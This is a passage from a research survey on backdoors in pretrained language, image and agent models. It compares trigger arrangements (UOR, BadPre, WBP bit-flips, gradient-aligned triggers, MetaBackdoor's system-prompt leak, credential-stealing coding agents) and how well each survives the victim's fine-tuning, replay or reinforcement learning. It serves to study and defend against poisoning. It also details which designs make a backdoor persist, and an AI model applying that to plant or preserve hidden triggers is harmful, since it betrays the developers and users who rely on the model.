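Planting more triggers improves the attacker's chances only if the triggers' vectors fall in the regions of different labels. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* compares a gradual arrangement, in which the vectors move in steps from one extreme to its opposite, with a symmetrical one, in which they are spread evenly around the output space. The table gives average coverage over ten repetitions for the first three rows, next to the coverage expected from random placement.

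| Dataset | Labels | Gradual (triggers) | Random | Symmetrical (triggers) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% (9) | 92% | 95% (8) | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% (9) | 92% | 90% (8) | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% (9) | 65% | 67.8% (8) | 61% |
| YouTube, more triggers | 9 | 58% (17) | 86% | 82% (16) | 85% |

The symmetrical arrangement does about as well as a random one, so designing it carefully seems to gain little. The gradual arrangement does much worse, probably because its neighbouring vectors are similar and tend to receive the same label. The study concludes that the labels' regions are spread evenly over the output space, which is consistent with these results.

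Du and colleagues' per-label average measures how reliably a trigger produces its label, which coverage in this table does not. That average is much lower for tasks with many labels. They compared the symmetrical arrangement with their own method, UOR, which learns a spread-out set of vectors instead of fixing them by hand. The table shows results for the version of UOR that also searches for suitable trigger words.

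| Dataset | Labels | Triggers | Symmetrical, per trigger | Symmetrical, per label | UOR, per trigger | UOR, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 98.5% | 75.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 6 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 97.2% | 36.7% | 92.3% | 77.8% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 15 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 93.9% | 75.8% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 15 | 65.8% | 33.9% | 89.9% | 74.7% |

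With the gradual arrangement on Yelp, the per-trigger average was 99.6% and the per-label average was exactly 20.0%. The six triggers evidently all led to the same one of the five labels, like the two triggers in the example above.

This can also happen with two labels. On a Twitter toxicity dataset, the symmetrical arrangement averaged 100% per trigger and 50% per label. If the only label it reached was "toxic", the backdoor would be useless to someone who wanted abuse to pass the filter.

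UOR reached more labels than either arrangement on all five datasets, but it did not reach every label on the larger tasks. With 15 triggers on DBPedia, it reached 64% of the labels with an ASR of at least 90%. Fifteen perfectly reliable triggers placed at random would reach 67%.

Zhang and colleagues found a more complete failure in image models with batch normalization, a common component that rescales a layer's values using averages over the data. In both the waste and traffic-sign tasks, all six triggers produced the same label. If each trigger had produced one of the two labels at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 32 for each task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models store the backdoor in the normalization weights, which behave differently once the victim's data replace the attacker's.

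### Success by task

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* also compares its backdoor, which uses no task data, with RIPPLES models poisoned with SST-2. The table gives the number of trigger insertions needed to change a prediction to the label that the trigger produces, averaged over five triggers.

| Victim's dataset | Average words | Task-agnostic | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
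| Amazon | 99 | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Yelp | 167 | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| IMDb | 299 | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| OffensEval | 38 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Twitter | 37 | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Jigsaw | 104 | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Enron | 327 | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Ling-Spam | 884 | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The two methods need the same number of insertions when the RIPPLES attacker has the victim's dataset, and the task-agnostic backdoor needs fewer in every other case. Part of its advantage on long reviews may arise because SST-2's passages are short. The measure also counts any resulting label as a success for the task-agnostic attacker, while a RIPPLES attacker on a sentiment task chose the label in advance.

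Spam detection is the hardest task for this backdoor too. Enron emails need more than three times as many triggers as IMDb reviews but are only slightly longer on average, so length alone does not explain the difference.

The study also fine-tuned a backdoored model to find names of people, places and organisations in text. With a trigger present, accuracy on the words in these names fell from 98.47% to almost zero, mostly because the model no longer recognised them as names.

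Most of these victims fine-tuned on only 8,000 examples. With more Amazon reviews, most triggers kept working until about 128,000, when some became much weaker, and none still worked at 512,000. By contrast, over 25 passes through the same data, the triggers weakened at first but then changed little, much as in Zhan and colleagues' agent experiments. According to the study, most datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, so many victims would not train on enough data to remove the backdoor.

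An attacker who doesn't know the task also can't tell which words the victim's training will change. In a sentiment classifier, the trigger "bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" needed 8.4, while the neutral word "can" needed only 2.1. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that triggers that appeared in the victim's Enron emails had an average ASR below 20%.

Du and colleagues also claim that task-specific backdoors planted with SST-2 mostly fail on other datasets, even IMDb, and that only the layerwise method transfers well. But Yang and colleagues found that a backdoor in a single word embedding survived the same change of dataset. Du and colleagues tested that method too, so its success appears to depend on details of the set-up.

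### When any wrong answer counts

Some task-agnostic attacks do not aim for a particular label. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) disrupt BERT's pretraining, in which the model learns to guess hidden words from their context. They train it to guess random words when a trigger is present, which they expect to spoil its output on any later task. They measure the fall in performance on ten tasks. The figures below are for triggered inputs. Where an input has two parts, the trigger is in the first.

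| Task | Measure | Clean model | BadPre model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Matthews correlation | 32.3 | 0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Accuracy | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Accuracy | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Pearson correlation | 88.0 | 60.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | Accuracy | 86.6 | 54.3 |
| Inference, three labels (MNLI) | Accuracy | 83.9 | 33.0 |
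| Inference from a question (QNLI) | Accuracy | 90.1 | 50.5 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | Accuracy | 66.4 | 47.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | F1 | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Finding names (CoNLL-2003) | F1 | 88.0 | 40.9 |

Chen and colleagues do not report which labels the triggered inputs received, but several results are consistent with a model that gives them all the same label. On MRPC, the F1 score for paraphrases is zero, so the model never correctly identified one. Accuracy is also the same whichever of the two sentences contains the trigger (31.62% on MRPC and 47.29% on RTE), as expected if the label never changes. The results near 50% on SST-2 and QNLI and near 33% on MNLI also fit this explanation, since the labels in those datasets are about equally common.

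If so, BadPre reached one label on each of these tasks, and the attacker could not control which. Chen and colleagues describe the result on CoLA as worse than random guessing, but random guessing or a constant answer would also give a Matthews correlation of zero. Their headline drop of "up to 100%" is therefore less dramatic than it seems.

The effect was smaller on question answering, where the model kept about four fifths of its F1 score. A variant of BadPre that taught the model to guess antonyms instead of random words did not transfer. On SST-2, for example, the model trained with this variant still classified 92.3% of triggered texts correctly.

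*WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest average success rate of these studies, 99.3%, but it also counts any wrong answer as a success. The victim downloads a clean model and fine-tunes it on a shared machine, where the attacker uses Rowhammer, a hardware fault that lets one program flip bits in another program's memory. The flipped bits make the model's vectors for triggered images very different from those for clean images.

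Cai and colleagues tested six image models on four tasks each. The success rate was at least 96.7% in all 24 combinations, with an average of 26 flipped bits. The rate counts a change to any wrong class as a success. It excludes images that already belong to the class the trigger usually produces, so correct predictions of that class don't count. On a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, each model had a nearly perfect success rate, but the attacker reached only one class and could not choose it. Triggered images went to class 38 in VGG16, 16 in ResNet18, 2 in DenseNet121 and 21 in EfficientNet.

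The 99.3% figure also comes from a different situation than a poisoned download. The attacker must run a program on the same physical machine during training, but can change the weights after fine-tuning has begun. The backdoors were durable, with an average success rate of 97.5% on traffic signs even when the victim trained ten times as long. The weakest results came with a high learning rate for the Adam optimiser, where the success rate on one vision transformer fell to 74.4%.

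*Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (2026) extends the idea to federated training, in which several parties train a shared model on their own data. The attacker has little or no training data and also aims only for an untargeted attack.

### Image models under full fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues argue in *Poison-then-Hide* that earlier backdoors for pretrained models assume either limited domain shift or a partly frozen encoder. They put NeuBA in the second group, but in Zhang and colleagues' original NeuBA experiments, the victim trains both the encoder and the head. Zhang and colleagues assume only that fine-tuning changes the encoder too little to remove the backdoor.

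Jin and colleagues' own tests suggest that this assumption can fail. They report NeuBA's success as the share of triggered images the model misclassifies, which must be compared with the model's errors on clean images.

| Model and victim's images | Errors on clean images | Errors on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tissue | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, aerial | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| CLIP, tissue | 5.6% | 5.6% |
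| CLIP, aerial | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2, tissue | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The trigger had almost no effect in any of these models. Batch normalization might explain the failure in ResNet-50, but not in the CLIP and DINOv2 models, which are vision transformers and do not use it. Zhang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 100% on a vision transformer, although on tasks with only two labels.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor or the backdoor never formed properly. In another test, on aerial images, Jin and colleagues report that NeuBA's success rate fell from 97.8% at release to 7.5% after fine-tuning. But at release, the model classified only 7.5% of clean aerial images correctly, so it would have misclassified nearly all triggered images even without a backdoor.

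Poison-then-Hide survives full fine-tuning much better, perhaps partly because its attacker can train on the victim's kind of task, which a task-agnostic attacker cannot do. Versions of the poisoned ResNet-50 that had learned this kind of task better tended to keep a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. However, the correlation was −0.46 for one of the earlier attacks, so learning the task does not help every method.

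Poison-then-Hide also sometimes failed when the attacker knew the labels. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for reading house numbers and tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with the same ten labels. The flip rate fell from 45.2% on house numbers to 1.1% on MNIST images, and to 0.04% when the victim also fine-tuned on MNIST. Most of the loss came from the change in the images rather than from forgetting, because the trigger had almost stopped working on handwritten digits before any fine-tuning on them.

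## Language models fine-tuned on a different task

When a victim fine-tunes a classifier for a new task, they discard the old head, and the attacker's target class may disappear with it. A generative language model instead has a last layer that scores every token in its vocabulary, and the victim keeps this layer for any new task. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) note in *Instructions as Backdoors* that generative models therefore avoid the mismatch between label sets that requires an attacker to retrain an encoder for each dataset.

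Suppose the attacker's target output is a refusal consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. For a triggered prompt x, the model gives the refusal the probability

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Fine-tuning can make this probability tiny, but the model can still produce the refusal. If the refusal has six tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, a model that samples its tokens produces the whole refusal 94% of the time. At 0.8 each, it does so 26% of the time. A model that always picks the most probable token produces the refusal every time in both cases, so its backdoor can weaken considerably before the ASR changes.

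Xu and colleagues plant backdoors by rewriting the instruction that accompanies a text, without changing the text or its label. On FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, their best method averaged an ASR of 95% across four classification datasets, compared with 17% for rare strings inserted into the texts. The poisoned models also responded to the rewritten instruction on 15 other datasets without further training. Xu and colleagues conclude that further training on clean data does not easily remove the backdoors. Cui and colleagues describe this result as evidence that a backdoor planted in one classification task may persist after fine-tuning on another. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which Zhan and colleagues cite, is another early report of poisoning that survives later training.

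If a victim fine-tunes a review classifier into a maths tutor, the trigger might still work in reviews, in maths questions, or in both. Cui and colleagues test the trigger only in reviews, so their results do not show whether an attacker could exploit the tutor through maths questions.

### Contradiction and drift

Fine-tuning on clean data from the backdoored task directly counteracts the backdoor, because the data pair nearly the same prompts with correct answers. Data from another task lack these corrections, but training on them still changes weights that the backdoor depends on, which may incidentally disrupt the backdoor or leave it intact.

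In simplified terms, let a be the language model's score for the refusal minus its score for the correct answer on a review without the trigger, and let b be the amount the trigger adds to a. On a review with the trigger, the model refuses if a + b is positive.

| Stage | a | b | a + b | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | −6 | 10 | 4 | yes |
| After clean reviews | −11 | 10 | −1 | no |
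| After maths, with little drift | −6 | 9 | 3 | yes |
| After maths, with much drift | −3 | 2 | −1 | no |

After a model is fine-tuned on clean reviews, the trigger pushes it toward the wrong label as strongly as before, but the model has become so confident in the correct label that the trigger no longer changes its answer. Maths training doesn't directly teach the model to label reviews, so it may even make the model less confident about them. After maths training, the backdoor therefore fails only if the trigger's own effect shrinks enough.

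Contradiction tends to slow as the model fits the clean reviews, while drift depends more on how far training moves the weights. A large gap between tasks could therefore help the attacker in a short fine-tuning run but give the backdoor little protection in a long one.

### Clean reviews, then code and maths

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 2,000 poisoned SST-2 examples, then fine-tuned the models for three epochs on 5,000 clean SST-2 examples. In a second stage, they trained the models on different tasks, using 5,000 maths word problems from GSM8K and 467 short programming problems from MBPP. The ASRs below are for triggered SST-2 prompts.

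| Model | Method | At release | After clean SST-2 | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Rare tokens | 100% | 70% | below 30% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Loss-optimised trigger | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Weight editing | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Gradient-aligned trigger | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Loss-optimised trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
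| Qwen 1.5B | Weight editing | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Gradient-aligned trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 1B | Loss-optimised trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 1B | Weight editing | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 1B | Gradient-aligned trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results for Qwen 1.5B suggest that contradiction is the stronger effect. Clean reviews removed the rare-token backdoor entirely and reduced the loss-optimised one from 100% to 4%. On the other two models, however, the code and maths stage weakened the loss-optimised backdoor more than clean reviews did, by 76 points compared with 9 on Qwen 0.5B and by 48 compared with 23 on Llama.

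The amount of training may explain part of this. The answer to a sentiment prompt is a single word, while a maths solution may contain dozens of tokens for the model to learn, so the same number of examples may change the weights by different amounts.

On Qwen 1.5B, the ASR rose from 4% to 17% even though the second stage contained no triggers. Every ASR is a whole percentage, which suggests that each was measured on 100 prompts. If so, the rise is about three standard errors, though variation between training runs could still explain it. A real rise would fit the simplified model if the later training reduced Qwen's confidence on reviews. In that case, a backdoor that seems to be gone after a clean-up can partly return when the victim trains on a different task.

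Weight editing appears very persistent, but its ASRs may not show a working backdoor. All six of its ASRs after fine-tuning lie between 48% and 55%. A model without a backdoor would score about 50% if the target is one of the two sentiment labels and the test includes both classes. Cui and colleagues specify the refusal as the target for the three poisoning methods. For weight editing, they follow an earlier study's set-up and do not restate its target.

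The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because trigger length changes with the model. The triggers have 3 tokens on Qwen 0.5B, 10 on Qwen 1.5B and 15 on Llama. All three models are small, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that developers now adapt.

### Replay and the order of training

Cui and colleagues used replay in the second stage, mixing old training data into the new to limit forgetting. For the two larger models, they added 2,000 clean SST-2 examples, about 27% of the second-stage data. Their main table implies that they did the same for the smallest model, but the appendix mentions replay only for the other two. The falls in the second stage could therefore come partly from training on more clean reviews.

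They compared training with and without replay for the gradient-aligned trigger on Qwen 1.5B. They also tried keeping some of the weights frozen.

| Training on code and maths | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | Maths accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen, no replay | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

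Drift can weaken a backdoor that training on clean reviews left intact. Without replay, the ASR fell from 100% to 67%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 94% to 81%. In the third row, there was less drift to weaken the backdoor, but the model also learned little about code.

Replay prevented the drop in ASR, whereas it should have lowered the ASR further if clean reviews contradicted the backdoor. Cui and colleagues attribute this to gradient alignment, but replay could also help by preserving the model's general ability to recognise and answer sentiment prompts, which the backdoor may need. Separating these explanations would require repeating the test with a trigger that clean reviews do weaken, since replay might speed up the removal of such a trigger.

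The poisoned model was also worse at maths than an unpoisoned model that went through the same training stages, with 41% accuracy compared with 59%. A victim who had trained both might notice the gap. However, the poisoned model reached 57% when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the stages and trained on code and maths first, so the backdoor may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

Fine-tuning in the reverse order barely affected the gradient-aligned backdoor, whose ASR was 99% after code and maths and 98% after the clean reviews that followed. Cui and colleagues do not specify whether this run used replay in the first stage. If it did not, code and maths lowered the ASR by 1 point when the backdoor was newly planted, but by 33 points when the clean reviews came first. The reviews would then have weakened the backdoor without changing its ASR. If it did, the run does not test code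 and maths on their own.

They did not reverse the order for the other methods, so their results don't show what happens to an ordinary backdoor when the victim fine-tunes the model directly on another task, as many victims would.

The gradient-aligned backdoor kept an ASR of 100% in two further tests. In the first, the SST-2 model was fine-tuned on SST-5, which grades sentiment on five levels. A classifier would need a new head for this change, but a generative model can still produce the refusal. In the second, the backdoor was planted in maths problems instead of reviews, and the two stages were repeated. The results show that the method can work beyond one pair of datasets, but not how well a trigger chosen without gradient alignment would work.

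### From programming to news

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a complete change of task without replay. Their backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever runs it. The trigger is input length, with a threshold of 64 tokens, so the text need not contain any particular word. They planted the backdoor using CodeAlpaca, a dataset of programming requests, then fine-tuned the model to classify AG News articles.

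The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model classified 91.55% of news articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning. Even after being trained to produce only topic labels, the model could still copy out a system prompt, which is much longer than a label and quite different from one.

Data from an unrelated task can still contradict this kind of trigger. Some AG News articles have 100 tokens or more, so they meet the length condition but have correct topic labels. A rare string such as "cf" would probably never appear in the same dataset, so the 40% figure may underestimate how well a backdoor with a rare-string trigger would survive the same fine-tuning.

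In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added correctly labeled examples that met the length condition to the data used to plant the backdoor. With 100 such examples, the ASR was 95% for a threshold, 87% for a range of lengths and 78% for one exact length. With 20, it was at least 97% for all three. The threshold seems fairly robust to correctly labeled examples, but the training data in this experiment also included poisoned examples that reinforced it, which are absent when a victim fine-tunes on clean data.

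The result may also depend on the length of the test inputs. Before fine-tuning, the model leaked 15% of system prompts at 60 tokens and all of them at 67. If fine-tuning raised the input length needed to trigger the backdoor instead of removing it, an attacker could still trigger it with longer inputs.

Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a backdoor can partly survive a change of task. It does not show that the backdoor survives better than it would have without the change, because they did not fine-tune the same model on clean programming data.

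### Software agents trained on similar tasks

Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker and the developer different data for the same type of task. Both used recorded attempts to fix software bugs from the SWE-smith collection. The two sets had no bugs in common, but they could include bugs from the same code repository. The developer fine-tuned each agent on 5,000 successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries new tasks and is rewarded based on the result.

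The trigger appeared either at a random point in the agent's work or at the first suitable point. The refined backdoors had extra training to increase backdoor strength and gradient compatibility. The unrefined ones had an attack success rate of 100% before fine-tuning when the trigger appeared at a random point.

| Model | Backdoor | Random point, after fine-tuning | Random point, after reinforcement learning | First point, after fine-tuning | First point, after reinforcement learning |
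|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Unrefined | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | Refined | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | Unrefined | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7B | Refined | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | Unrefined | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 30B | Refined | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Fine-tuning on similar tasks removed most of each unrefined backdoor. This fits the contradiction account, because the developer's examples show the correct action in situations much like those where the attacker taught the model to steal credentials. The results show no steady trend with model size.

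Even a low ASR can matter for an agent that reads many files. If the trigger has an independent 7% chance of working each time, the attacker has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters. Successes may cluster in certain kinds of files, which would lower this chance.

The 30B model is a less convincing case than its size suggests, because the attack lowered its performance enough to give a developer good reason to reject it. Before the attack, it solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. It solved 6.7% after the attacker planted the backdoor and 5.3% after the developer's fine-tuning. The smaller models solved none of the tasks before the attack, so planting the backdoor could not lower their scores.

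Reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most 2 points when the trigger was at a random position, but it probably moved the weights very little. The learning rate was at most 5e-7 for 150 steps, compared with 5e-5 for 3,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. With an Adam-type optimiser, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far a weight can move, and this product is about 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning. The result is therefore weak evidence that backdoors would survive longer reinforcement learning or a higher learning rate.

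The two larger increases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, are also uncertain. Each ASR comes from 100 test cases, so both changes are less than two standard errors. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increases are reproducible. The general result is more credible than the increases because they cite two earlier cases, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which backdoors remained active through reinforcement learning.

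### Partial overlap between the attacker's and developer's data

In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues report results from the earlier, partly overlapping data split that they also used for their sweeps of strength and compatibility. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning with the trigger at a random point.

| Model | Backdoor | Separate tasks | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Unrefined | 8% | 49% |
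| 3B | Refined | 21% | 74% |
| 7B | Unrefined | 20% | 40% |
| 7B | Refined | 74% | 80% |

Overlap seems to help the attacker, which is the opposite of what we would expect from simple contradiction. But the data used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete recordings with the developer's 5,000, and two recordings can hardly explain a 41-point increase on the 3B model.

The count covers only exact matches, so it misses different attempts to fix the same bug. If there were many such attempts, the poisoned model would already have learned much of what it could learn from the developer's data, so fine-tuning on those data would change the weights less. The attacker's training set also contained clean recordings, so the model could have learned the developer's tasks along with the backdoor.

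The earlier division may also have made the test easier. If the attacker had trained on bugs that appeared in the test, the model would already have seen similar triggered inputs. This would matter most when the trigger comes early, because every attempt at a bug starts from the same task description. In that setting, the unrefined 7B backdoor had an ASR of 51% with overlap and 2% without it. Reinforcement learning then raised the ASR with overlap to 70%. These results fit this explanation, but the exact-match counts do not measure how often bugs recurred, and the two divisions also involve different training runs.

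The refinement step tests more directly whether access to the developer's data helps the attacker. In the earlier division, the attacker's clean examples for refinement included 470 of the developer's recordings. Refinement raised the ASR on the 7B model by 40 points with this overlap and by 54 without it. On the 3B model, it raised the ASR by 25 points with the overlap and by 13 without it. The overlap gave no consistent advantage, although the different starting ASRs make the increases hard to compare.

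Zhan and colleagues also adapted Cui and colleagues' gradient-aligned trigger to the 7B agent, again with overlapping data. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the original trigger and 80% for the original trigger with refinement. The 12-point advantage over the original trigger is less than two standard errors. Combining the gradient-aligned trigger with refinement gave 100%, but they did not repeat this test with separate data. The near-perfect persistence in the sentiment experiments therefore does not necessarily carry over to agents.

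### One backdoor fine-tuned on three image tasks

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024), a study of image models, comes closest to isolating the effect of a different task. It used a vision transformer that produces images and infers the task from an example pair. For instance, given a rainy photograph and a clear version of it, the model removes the rain from another photograph. Like a language model, it needs no new head for a new task.

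The researchers taught the model to produce a plain green image when a rainy photograph contained a green square. They then fine-tuned separate copies for five epochs on different amounts of clean data, one for rain removal, one for segmentation (marking which object each pixel belongs to), and one for brightening dark photographs.

The table shows how much the trigger reduced structural similarity, a measure of how closely the output resembles the correct image. The reduction was about 52% before fine-tuning, and a smaller reduction afterward means less of the backdoor remains. The dataset sizes are calculated from the number of images Abad and colleagues poisoned and their poisoning rate.

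| Fine-tuning task | Images in full dataset | 1% of data | 10% of data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain removal (backdoored task) | about 13,000 | 54.1% | 51.8% | 16.5% |
| Segmentation | about 20,000 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 43.5% |
| Brightening | about 480 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 49.4% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on more data removes more of the backdoor, even when the data come from another task. In their results, however, the type of data mattered more than the number of images. Fine-tuning on segmentation used about 7,000 more images than fine-tuning on rain removal, yet it removed much less of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on brightening removed the least, but its very small dataset could explain this.

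On another measure, which compares the images pixel by pixel, the trigger still reduced quality by 30.5% after full training on rain removal and by 50.9% after segmentation. The backdoor was again weaker after rain removal, but it remained in both cases. Abad and colleagues count a reduction of more than 30% as a successful attack, so by this measure even the copy trained on rain removal is backdoored, though only barely.

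Training on the backdoored task did not always remove the backdoor. When Abad and colleagues planted the backdoor in segmentation instead, full fine-tuning on clean segmentation data reduced the loss of accuracy only from 90% to 73%. For a backdoor in brightening, the loss of structural similarity fell only from 36% to 34%. The brightening backdoor was nearly intact by this measure, although they describe it as successfully removed.

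Abad and colleagues compare tasks for only one backdoor and do not report how much results varied between runs. Their experiment also uses images, so it supports the contradiction account but does not show how large the effect would be in a language model.

### Whether a larger gap helps the attacker

For generative models, a larger gap between the poisoning data and the fine-tuning data probably helps an ordinary backdoor survive a limited amount of fine-tuning. The best evidence is Abad and colleagues' comparison, in which clean data from the backdoored task removed more of the backdoor than a larger dataset from another task did. Backdoors also weakened sharply when Qwen 1.5B was fine-tuned on clean reviews and when software agents were fine-tuned on similar tasks. These results are consistent with the same conclusion, but neither experiment had a matched group trained only on a different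 task.

The advantage is not reliable. Fine-tuning on code and maths weakened even the gradient-aligned backdoor when the victim did not replay clean reviews, and a length-triggered backdoor lost more than half its ASR when the task changed from programming to news. In two of Cui and colleagues' three models, the loss-optimised backdoor weakened more in the later stage than it had on clean reviews. Replay and earlier training make that result hard to interpret, but it is enough to show that an attacker cannot assume a backdoor will survive a change of task.

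A larger gap between the old and new tasks also makes a surviving backdoor less useful to the attacker if the victim stops giving the model prompts from the old task. For example, a backdoor that makes the model refuse only film-review prompts does little harm in a maths tutor. A backdoor that causes a more general behaviour, such as leaking a system prompt, could remain useful across many tasks.

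For a direct test, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one poisoned language model on clean data from the backdoored task, a different task, or a mixture of the two, with the same number of training tokens in each group and several runs per group. They would then measure the ASR on prompts from both tasks and how far the weights had moved. If contradiction is the main cause, data from the backdoored task should remove more of the backdoor for the same amount of movement. If drift is the main cause, the ASR should depend mostly on how far the weights moved, regardless of the fine-tuning task.
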